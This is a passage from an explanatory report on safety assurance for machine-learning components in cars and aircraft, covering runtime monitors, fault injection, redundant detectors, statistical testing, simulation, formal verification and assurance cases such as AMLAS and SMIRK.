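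| Stuck within the valid range | The estimate stays at 60% while the battery charges | Voting between redundant inputs or models | Detect deviations in operation, and use test patterns |
| Oscillation | The estimate jumps between 40% and 60% | Correlation between sensors | Detect deviations in operation |

All four failure modes appear on both the monitor's side and the model's, so the monitor does not fully cover any of them. Skoglund and colleagues describe the monitor as handling only some of the failure modes. The established tests for ordinary safety mechanisms apply to the monitor's checks, while the part left to the model needs the additional methods of ISO/PAS 8800.

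### What a stuck bit does to the estimate

The team then tested how sensitive the network is to corrupted inputs. They used a network that other researchers had trained, which reads 300 successive measurements for each estimate. The computer stores each measurement as a 64-bit number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In each run, the team forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They excluded the first two bits because changing them could crash the program instead of altering the estimate. The remaining 62 bits, three inputs and two kinds of fault give 372 combinations.

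Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. The size of the change in the data did not predict this order. With bits stuck at 0, the temperature data changed the most but affected the estimate the least, so an engineer who looked only at the corrupted data would have protected the wrong input first. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that the network gives the inputs different weights internally, which makes its behaviour hard to predict from the data.

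The position of the bit also mattered. Faults in bits 3 to 12, which belong to the exponent and set the number's order of magnitude, did far more damage than faults in the later bits. Bits 3 to 10 were already 1 in all the data, so forcing them to 1 changed nothing. Forcing bit 11 of the voltage to 1 had an effect only when the battery was less than about 44 percent full, because the scaled voltage was then below 0.5 and the bit was 0. A test on a nearly full battery would have missed this fault.

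The same arithmetic shows which faults a simple range check could catch. If bit 11 sticks at 1, a scaled voltage of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. If bit 10 sticks at 0, a voltage of 0.8 becomes 0.05, which is within the range. To catch the second fault, the monitor would have to compare the reading with earlier values or another sensor. If the monitor and the network use the same faulty voltage reading, the fault could cause both to fail.

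The experiment shows that single faults can greatly distort this network's estimate, but it does not establish how safe the battery is. The data came from discharging at room temperature, whereas the hazard arises during charging, though the team considered the results illustrative for charging too. They also compared each estimate with the one from uncorrupted data, using error measures that ignore direction, so the results do not separate dangerous underestimates from overestimates. Most importantly, they left testing the monitor for future work. To show that the monitor meets its requirement, someone would have to inject the same faults while it is running and count how often it withholds a dangerous estimate in time.

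### When no simple check gives the answer

Engineers know the voltage and temperature limits of a battery, but no comparably simple rule can decide whether an image contains a pedestrian. A plausibility check can still reject some errors, such as a pedestrian who appears to move at 80 km/h or an object whose position disagrees with the radar data. It is less useful when the camera misses someone, because then there is no output to check. Only another source of information, such as the radar, can reveal the missing pedestrian.

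Another approach is to recognise images on which the detector is likely to fail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway during a landing:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor measures properties such as brightness and the number of edges in the image, and rejects values that are extreme compared with the training images.
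- A model monitor compares values inside the network with those that occurred during correct detections in training.

The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the network had seen in training. The table scales the results to 1,000 images and adds the error rate among the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Wrong results missed | Good results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
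|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the wrong results, but they also rejected 311 good ones, so an accepted result was only slightly more trustworthy than it would have been without them. The unfamiliar-input monitor did little better than chance. It rejected 191 images and caught 41 wrong results, while rejecting 191 images at random would have caught about 39.

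Whether to use all three depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Compared with the model monitor alone, the combination catches 57 more wrong results and rejects 245 more good ones, or about 4.3 extra false alarms for each extra catch. This could be worthwhile if a false alarm only makes the pilot fly another approach and a missed error could cause a crash. However, a system that rejects two images in five may be unavailable too often to rely on. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability was still too low for safety-critical use.

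They used a strict criterion for a correct result, requiring an IoU of 0.7, and deliberately chose a simple monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The monitor worked much better on badly corrupted images. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of images and the monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Under medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 386 of 1,000 images and the monitor caught 60 of those errors. A developer therefore cannot assume that a monitor that detects noise will also detect a frosted lens.

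### Predicting misses instead of unfamiliarity

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images may not predict a detector's mistakes, because the detector may find every pedestrian in a street with unusual colours yet miss someone half hidden in an ordinary scene. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured how well monitors predict that a detector will miss a person. The score is the probability that a monitor ranks a random image with a missed person as more dangerous than one with no missed person, so guessing gives 50 percent. On ordinary photographs, three monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs scored between 52.5 and 54.3 percent.

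Their own monitor scored 92.9 percent. They trained it on examples of the detector's successes and failures, and it compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose image network. On ordinary photographs, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 percent in all images. In bad weather, which matters greatly for a car, the share rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent with the same threshold.

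This monitor is no longer simple, because it contains two neural networks in addition to the detector. Its developers therefore need data requirements, tests and safety analysis for it too. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that running the second image network adds significant processing time, which could make a car brake too late.

### Do different versions make different mistakes?

Engineers can instead run several detectors and compare their results. As the fault tree example showed, the benefit depends on how often the detectors fail together. Software engineers faced the same question long before they used neural networks for detection.

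Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on one million random cases. Every version was correct in more than 99 percent of the cases, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed.

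The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in at least two versions, and students at different universities shared some of them. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may improve reliability less than a calculation predicts if it assumes that versions fail independently, not that redundancy is useless. They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications.

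Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had described their work inaccurately. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli objected more generally that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely high reliability that life-critical software needs.

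Trained detectors also share errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted missed and false objects. They reported the share of objects that both detectors in a pair got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. These two shares add up to the sum of the detectors' error rates, which limits how many errors the pair could share if they were independent:

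independent shared errors ≤ ((both wrong + at least one wrong) ÷ 2)²

| Pair | At least one wrong | Both wrong | Most that independence would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from the same family | 25.0% | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| FCOS and SSD, with different designs | 32.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Choosing different designs more than halved the shared errors but did not make errors independent. Adding a second model helped about as much as adding four cameras. YOLOv8n alone got 19.4 percent of objects wrong. The shared error rate was 9.6 percent when YOLOv8n was paired with a different model, RT-DETR, and 9.7 percent when YOLOv8n ran on five cameras. The cameras were at most 60 centimetres from the centre, so placing them further apart might have given a different result.

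### Deciding which channel to believe

When only one of two detectors is right, the car still needs a rule for combining their outputs. Accepting any object that either detector reports reduces misses but adds false alarms, while requiring agreement does the opposite. FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors of all 21 pairs, yet their combined mean average precision was 0.551 under the first rule and 0.445 under the second, both below the 0.570 that FCOS reached alone. The best pair reached 0.591, barely more than the 0.588 of the best single detector. Nagao and Machida therefore recommend measuring shared errors before choosing a voting rule, but a safety team also has to measure the misses and false alarms the chosen rule produces.

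Voting fails when most channels make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 language models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

Buying models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' language models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. These studies do not give a rate for pedestrian detectors, but they are a reason to measure shared errors even between models from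 different suppliers.

The problem can also affect ordinary code written by language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with programs from twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently. A team that uses one language model to write both a braking controller and its monitor should therefore check whether the two programs contain the same misunderstanding.

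### Staying out of trouble, and getting out of it

If neither a monitor nor a second detector is good enough in some condition, engineers can switch the function off there. In the fault tree example, the camera missed 0.2 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 8.2 percent in heavy rain, or 1 percent overall. If the car hands control to the driver whenever a sensor detects heavy rain, and the sensor detects it in 95 percent of cases, the camera's average miss rate while the function is active falls to about 0.24 percent. If the sensor detects only half of the cases, the rate is about 0.62 percent. The network is unchanged, but meeting the requirement now depends on the rain sensor and on a driver who is ready to take over in poor visibility.

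Every monitor also needs something safe to switch to. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when two programs disagreed. A train can stop safely at a signal, but an aircraft has to keep flying. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs that controlled the flaps and slats disconnected the system, and backup procedures allowed the crew to continue the flight and land.

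For a car, the safe state can depend on the moment. Stopping the charging of a parked car is usually harmless, but cutting off the battery on a motorway could leave the car without power in fast traffic. The fallback also has to work in time:

time to detect the failure + time to switch + time to reach the safe state < time until harm

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers almost 140 metres in the five seconds a driver may need to take over. That delay may be acceptable when rain is slowly getting heavier, but not when the detector has missed a pedestrian 16 metres ahead. The missed pedestrian requires another channel that can brake immediately. That channel must also not depend on whatever has failed. If spray has blocked the camera's view, a fallback that uses the same camera to steer to the roadside will not help.

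## How much testing shows that the built system meets its requirements?

Each monitor, second detector and fallback has its own requirement, such as the share of dangerous outputs a monitor must catch. Testers must show that the built system meets these requirements as well as those on the AI component. If a requirement sets a maximum failure rate, they can calculate how many trials they need.

### Trials without a failure

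In the simplest test, the system passes if it completes a fixed number of trials without failing. Suppose it fails in a share p of trials, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a system exactly at the permitted failure rate would pass by luck no more than 5 percent of the time:

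(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Permitted failure rate | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If each trial is a kilometre of driving, the last row corresponds to the hands-off example's criterion of one undesired event per million kilometres. Twenty cars each driving 500 km a day would take 300 days to cover 3 million km.

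For low rates, n is close to 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the formula to object detection with lidar, a laser sensor, and requires this number of trials in each condition. For the stop-sign detector, testing 59 signs in each of the 1,080 viable combinations of weather, light and damage would take 63,720 signs and would only support a claim that the miss rate is below 5 percent in each combination.

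The 95 percent confidence means that a system that violates the limit would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit. The test can also reject a system that meets the limit. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore has testers choose a sample size that limits both kinds of error.

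To reject fewer good systems, testers can permit some failures and run more trials. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, they need about 4,740 trials if they permit one failure and about 6,300 if they permit two. They have to choose the number of permitted failures before the test starts, because a team that keeps extending a test until the result looks good will eventually pass some bad systems. In the earlier rain test, the camera missed 14 of 400 pedestrians, which was exactly its limit of 3.5 percent. For testers to show with 95 percent confidence that it met the limit, it could have missed at most 7 of 400, or 25 of 1,000.

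A measured failure rate above the limit can also be inconclusive. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated rate of 0.003 and a limit of 0.001. If the estimate comes from 3 failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.009, so the system may still meet its limit.

### When 3,000 frames are only 50 trials

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. With nearly 60 frames of each stop sign, 2,995 frames may show only 50 signs. If the detector either finds a sign in every frame or misses it in every frame, the team effectively has only 50 trials. Fifty trials without a failure support a miss rate below 5.8 percent, whereas 2,995 independent trials would support one below 0.1 percent. Counting each approach to a sign as one trial helps, but 50 approaches on the same foggy morning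 are still not fully independent because they share the same weather.

Using the same test set repeatedly also invalidates the calculation. A detector that misses 5 percent of signs has a 4.8 percent chance of passing the 59-trial test by luck. If a team tries 20 such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. Versions of one model usually share many errors, which lowers this figure, but a pass after several attempts is still weaker evidence than a pass on the first. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already adjusted a classifier to pass.

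The test conditions also have to match those on the road. The camera in the fault tree example missed 1 percent of pedestrians overall when 10 percent of encounters were in heavy rain. If only 2 percent of the test encounters are in heavy rain, the measured miss rate is 0.36 percent. Driving further in the same mix of weather would make this figure more precise, but it would still be too low.

Some test sets deliberately over-represent difficult conditions. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, people outside the development team create the verification data. They include extra images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. These images are good for finding weaknesses, but the overall miss rate on them is not the miss rate on the road. To estimate the road rate, the team has to weight the result for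 each condition by how often that condition occurs, as Dong and colleagues did with their cells. Similarly, methods that search for inputs on which the model fails can find a failure quickly, but they do not show how often it would happen in use.

### From the model to the finished car

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers test the AI components first and then the integrated system. According to Hawkins, each component test needs a pass/fail criterion. Testers choose the cases partly by established methods from ISO 26262, such as testing at the boundaries of a requirement. For a detector that must find stop signs within 80 metres, they would include signs just under 80 metres away.

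The following example, with invented results, uses the requirement to detect stop signs in 95 percent of those frames. The team fixes each problem before moving to the next level.

| Level | What the testers run | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The network, on stored images | Finds the sign in 97% of frames | None, it passes |
| AI system | The network with the code before and after it | 93% | The clean-up code rejects 4% of frames as too dark |
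| Target hardware | The same software on the car's computer under full load | 92% | The computer skips one frame in 20 |
| Complete car | The car on real roads | 97%, but the car drives past some signs | The object database fills up on busy streets and discards them |

None of these causes could have appeared one level earlier. The model test did not include the clean-up code, and the desktop computer in the second test was fast enough to process every frame. The last cause comes from a detail in Hawkins's design, where the database of nearby objects has limited space and has to merge or discard some of them. The car violates the safety goal even though the detector meets its requirement in the complete car.

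Testing only the complete car would not be enough either. If the map already shows a stop sign, the car stops whether or not the detector finds it. The detector's misses would show up only when the car came to a new sign that was not yet on the map.

### What a simulated kilometre is worth

Simulation lets a team repeat a near-collision thousands of times without endangering anyone. The draft *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (ISO/IEC, 2025) recommends it for systems such as automated cars, partly because it is safer, gives quick feedback during development and lets teams test rare situations. Simulation can also reduce the work of collecting and labelling enough real test data.

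A million simulated kilometres give a precise estimate of the failure rate only in the simulator. Skoglund and colleagues require the team to validate the entire process that generates the virtual data, and to compare the results with real data, before applying the estimate to the road.

Engineers can check a simulator by repeating real tests in it and comparing the results case by case. Suppose a car fails 10 of 100 tests on a track. The simulator reproduces 4 of these failures and adds 2 that did not happen on the track. It agrees with the track in 92 of 100 cases but misses 6 of the 10 failures, so a team that relied on it would underestimate the danger. The comparison should therefore focus on the failures and on how narrowly the car avoided others, measured for example by the distance left when it stopped.

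A successful comparison between the simulator and track tests applies only to similar conditions. For example, a comparison in light rain at 50 km/h does not support simulated tests in heavy rain at 100 km/h. The simulation also has to run the released software with realistic processing times. If the team wants to estimate a failure rate, situations have to occur in the simulation as often as they do in traffic.

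Some doubts about simulation also apply to track testing. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, testers re-enact a rare traffic scenario 1,000 times on a track. They draw the conditions for each run at random from a distribution learned from data from vehicles on the road. Using real sensors and brakes removes many of the doubts about a simulator, but the result still depends on how well the road data describe the rare scenario.

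### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a defined set, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose. The two are easy to confuse, as the stop-sign use case shows.

The chosen model kept the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5 in a test that used *DeepCert*, by Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021). This method adds haze by mixing each pixel with a haze colour:

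new pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 0.5, half of each pixel's value comes from the haze, and at ε = 1 the image is a solid colour. The formula makes the haze equally thick everywhere, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Hawkins wanted to show that the detector is at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but the result includes no measurement of human drivers.

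In test mode, DeepCert tries one haze level at a time to find where the model starts to misread an image. In proof mode, it checks every level from 0 up to a chosen limit. Paterson and colleagues built six networks to recognise speed-limit signs in images of 32 × 32 pixels. They used proof mode only on the two smallest networks, which were right on 82 and 85 percent of ordinary test images, and only for 30 images each. They only tested their two best networks, which were right on more than 98 percent and included model 3B. Hawkins also calls the chosen model "Model 3b" but does not state which mode produced the haze result, so it is safer to treat that result as a test.

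For the 30 signs, both modes found the same haze levels. But in a second set of images, one network misread a picture at a haze level of 0.0723, read it correctly at 0.18, and misread it again at 0.365. The test found only the error at 0.365, because it searches by repeatedly halving the range of haze levels. Once the network had passed at 0.25, the test checked only thicker haze.

Engineers can try to prove that a network is correct for all permitted inputs by writing the network and those inputs as mathematical constraints and adding the condition that the output is wrong. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies all the constraints. Any input it finds is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the network is correct for the whole set. This method becomes very slow for large networks. Faster methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output, but the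 range may be too wide to prove a property that is true.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current state of neural network verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 inputs, about 13,000 weights | Safe turn advice over ranges of aircraft states |
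| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | The sign stays the same when every pixel changes slightly |
| Reduced version of the YOLO detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still reports the same object |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million weights | The class stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change |

The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The main part had 24 groups of tasks, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This 94 percent success rate may not hold for the networks in cars, because participants voted on which groups to include and the people who proposed the tasks had often simplified the networks. *LipSSD*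 (2026) states that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large object detectors.

Most of the properties for image networks also cover only one image and slight changes to its pixels. The traffic-sign tasks used three images per network. A proof that a network recognises those three signs despite such changes gives no assurance about a fourth sign. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, trace the underlying problem to the gap between a requirement such as "Always detect pedestrians" and the pixels a network receives. They propose using models trained on both images and text to measure how well a test set covers features such as weather, but they have not yet reported results.

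The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. They also point out that many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A proof about the original network therefore does not necessarily apply to the 8-bit version in the car.

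Formal verification is most useful today for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, where engineers can state the safe output for a whole range of situations. For a camera-based detector, formal verification can supplement the tests but can't replace them.

### From a failed test to a corrected requirement

Suppose the stop-sign system is allowed to miss at most 2 percent of signs in fog (the figures here are invented). Testers drive past 300 signs in real fog, and the system misses 18, or 6 percent, so it fails the test.

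The team first works out how the failure affects the car. Suppose the map contains 90 percent of stop signs, and the signs it lacks are no harder to see than the others. Even with the map's help, the car would overlook 0.6 percent of signs in fog. The permitted rate is 0.2 percent, so the failure is still unacceptable.

The team replays the recordings through each part of the system to find the cause. The network finds 12 of the 18 signs when it receives the original frames. The clean-up code had rejected those frames because it misclassified their low contrast as a camera fault. For the other 6 signs, the network received the frames but still missed the sign. Visibility was below 50 metres in all 6 cases, and the training images contained only artificial haze of uniform thickness.

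Retraining alone would have left two thirds of the misses in place. The team therefore makes three changes:

- Requirement: the clean-up code shall accept any frame with at least the contrast found at 50 metres' visibility. Nobody had written this down before.
- Data: the training set shall include real fog of different densities.
- Operating conditions: the function shall switch off when visibility is below 50 metres, since no camera could then see a sign 80 metres away.

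Hawkins mentions that verification may lead to a fog limit like this. The AI team can't impose it alone, because the vehicle team has to find a way to measure visibility and hand over control safely.

The team then tests the new version on 300 new signs in fog with visibility of at least 50 metres. It can miss at most one if the test is to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the 2 percent limit. The team can still use the 18 old recordings to check that the errors do not return, but they no longer count as independent evidence because the team used them to make the changes. The team also has to repeat the tests for false stop signs, since a system that accepts murkier images may detect signs that are not there. Finally, the team adds the rejected frames to the safety analysis as a new cause of missed signs.

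The most obvious repair is sometimes impractical. If the clean-up code came from a supplier who had it certified separately, changing it could mean repeating the certification. The team might then change the architecture instead, for example by adding a second path that sends rejected frames to the network.

### Failure rates too low to test

Testing works well for limits such as 2 percent or 1 in 1,000, but some safety requirements are far stricter. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours for a key aircraft component, while the best image classifiers on a standard benchmark were wrong about once in 100 images. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that the component meets that limit. A thousand aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take more than 800 years to fly that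 many hours in total.

Testing alone cannot support such a claim. Engineers have four ways to reduce the amount of testing required, each of which adds an assumption that needs its own evidence.

They can use prior evidence, such as results from an earlier version. Bayesian statistics combines this with the new results. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* starts without any such evidence and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After k failures in n trials, the estimated rate is

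(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no failures in 1,000 trials, the estimated failure probability is about 0.1 percent, but the 95 percent upper limit is about 0.3 percent, almost the same as the rule of three gives. Greatly reducing the amount of testing requires strong prior evidence. If a team has 10,000 hours of tests and wants to claim a rate of one failure per billion hours, nearly all the evidence has to come from other sources. A retrained network may differ too much from its predecessor for the predecessor's record to count as that evidence.

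Decomposition divides the target among several components. Suppose a camera may miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and a radar 1 in 1,000. Testing each limit separately takes about 3,300 encounters without a miss. Testing directly that both sensors miss the same pedestrian no more than once in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000. But the smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently. To check this, the team would have to test the radar on about 3,000 pedestrians that the camera misses. If the camera misses 1 in 100, collecting them would take about 300,000 encounters, as many as the direct test. The team can reduce this number only by causing camera misses deliberately, for example with glare or spray on a track, and then it has to show that these misses resemble those on the road.

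A monitor can reduce the testing in a similar way. In the earlier example, a model produced a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours and a monitor had to catch 99.9 percent of these outputs. The team could test the model for 3,000 hours and feed the monitor 2,995 dangerous outputs, instead of testing the whole system for 3 million hours. This is probably the most convincing reply when the monitor is simple enough to inspect, as it might be for a battery. It is much weaker for a pedestrian detector, because the test outputs may not include the kinds of error the model will make.

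In a staged release, the company starts with a few cars in easy conditions and expands as evidence accumulates. If the true rate is one serious event per million kilometres, 10,000 cars that each drive 100 km a day would cause about one a day, while 100 cars would cause about one every 100 days. The smaller fleet needs 300 days to cover 3 million km, and the result applies only to the roads, speeds and weather of that stage. The cars expose other road users to the risk during that time, so the company needs good evidence from tests and analysis before it releases the first car.

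## Who checks that the safety analysis itself is sound?

Before a company releases the first car, somebody has to judge whether the tests and analyses together justify releasing it. The developers set out their reasons and evidence in an assurance case, such as the one that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. People who did not write the assurance case then look for weaknesses in it.

### One line of an assurance case

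An assurance case breaks a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians", into narrower claims until a test result or a record can support each one. Traceability shows which test belongs to which requirement, and the argument adds the reason the test's result is good enough.

The following table traces one line through an invented case, using the rain limit from the fault tree. It contains a deliberate gap.

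| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in heavy rain |
| Vehicle requirement | Camera and radar shall both miss the same pedestrian in at most 2 of 100,000 encounters |
| Detector requirement | The camera detector shall miss at most 3.5% of pedestrians in heavy rain, by day and by night |
| Data requirement | At least 8,000 training images show heavy rain, half of them at night |
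| Measure | The training record lists 8,140 such images, 4,090 of them taken at night |
| Test | 600 pedestrians in heavy rain, on drives between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. |
| Result | 12 missed, which supports a miss rate below 3.5% with 95% confidence |
| Claim | The detector meets its requirement for heavy rain |

The testers drove only in daylight, so nothing supports the claim for the night, even though every row has an entry and the statistics are correct. A reviewer will find this gap by comparing the wording of the requirement with that of the test, but will approve the line if they only check for empty rows. The team can then test at night, or limit the claim to daylight and ask the vehicle team to switch the function off on rainy nights.

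### AMLAS, a method for trained components

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for building such a case. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the trained component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements on the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
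4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that played no part in its development.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template for part of the argument with their own claims and evidence. They can return to an earlier stage if, for example, verification shows that the model fails in some conditions.

AMLAS covers only the trained component. It takes the safety requirements from the system's safety analysis and explicitly records the assumption that they are correct. The evidence for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. AMLAS also focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a version for reinforcement learning.

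### A complete case for a simulated car

Companies rarely publish their assurance cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the trained component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The operating conditions are very easy: a straight country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case consists of 34 documents and other items of evidence.

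SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then classifies whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, an input checker compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. The car brakes only if that part of the image passes the check.

The team identified two hazards. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake hard for no reason, which the driver can do almost nothing about. The input checker is meant to prevent this unnecessary braking.

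The team derived numerical limits for the detector and linked them to 19 data requirements. It generated images of eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, and used different human figures for training, internal testing and verification. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then tested it on about 209,000 verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With input checker |
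|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the input checker, the detector exceeds the limit on false detections. The checker cuts false detections by more than 90%, but it raises the number of misses at close range from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

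The last row does not support that conclusion. The written requirement is that in 99 percent of sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five. Only 1 percent of sequences may therefore exceed that limit, but the test report allows 3 percent. With the input checker, 2.3 percent exceed it, so the component passes the test but fails the requirement.

There is also a problem with one of the pedestrian figures that can't be seen in the averages. The verification images show a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The input checker causes 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them are images of the construction worker. If the three figures appear about equally often at that distance, the system misses him in roughly 9 percent of images. The 7 percent limit applies to all pedestrians together, so the system still meets it. But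 the component is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the training images contained no construction worker.

Once the input checker rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as unfamiliar from then on. If the checker rejects the construction worker in the first frame, the car will not brake for him later, and only the driver can prevent the collision.

### What the simulated drives leave open

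The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, direction and speed. The 25 scenarios cover every pair of conditions at least once, but not every combination of three. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of 13 scenarios with simple shapes. It passed again when the team varied the numerical values in the scenarios by up to 10 percent.

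The construction worker appears in only 4 of the 25 scenarios. If the system rejected him at random in 9 percent of first frames, it would still pass all four about 69 percent of the time. The complete-system test therefore does little to settle the question that the image test raises.

In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was initially travelling at 16 metres per second and hit them at 15.99, or 58 km/h. The top-level requirement is only that SMIRK shall start braking when a collision is imminent, so this counts as a pass. An assessor should ask why braking had almost no effect. The car and pedestrian would take about a second to meet, and half a second of hard braking would normally reduce the car's speed by about 4 metres per second.

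The simulator raises further doubts. Only the clouds vary in the background, so the detector never had to tell a pedestrian from a road sign or a tree. All the pedestrians give the same radar signal. The input checker ignores objects within 10 metres because it was unreliable at that range. Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK must never control a real vehicle, and they mention earlier work in which similar tests gave considerably different results in two simulators. Their safety case is valuable because they published enough detail for outsiders to find its weak points.

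### What an independent assessor does

An assessor cannot repeat all the work, so they sample it. They might follow one severe hazard down to the raw test data, then start from a test result and trace it back up. They can interview the people who did the work and ask for the records behind a rating.

A small sample can miss gaps in a safety case. Suppose a case has 300 traced lines and 15 of them contain a gap. A random sample of 30 lines has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the 15. If only 3 lines contain a gap, the chance falls to 27 percent. Assessors therefore also choose lines deliberately, especially those with the most severe hazards or results close to the limit.

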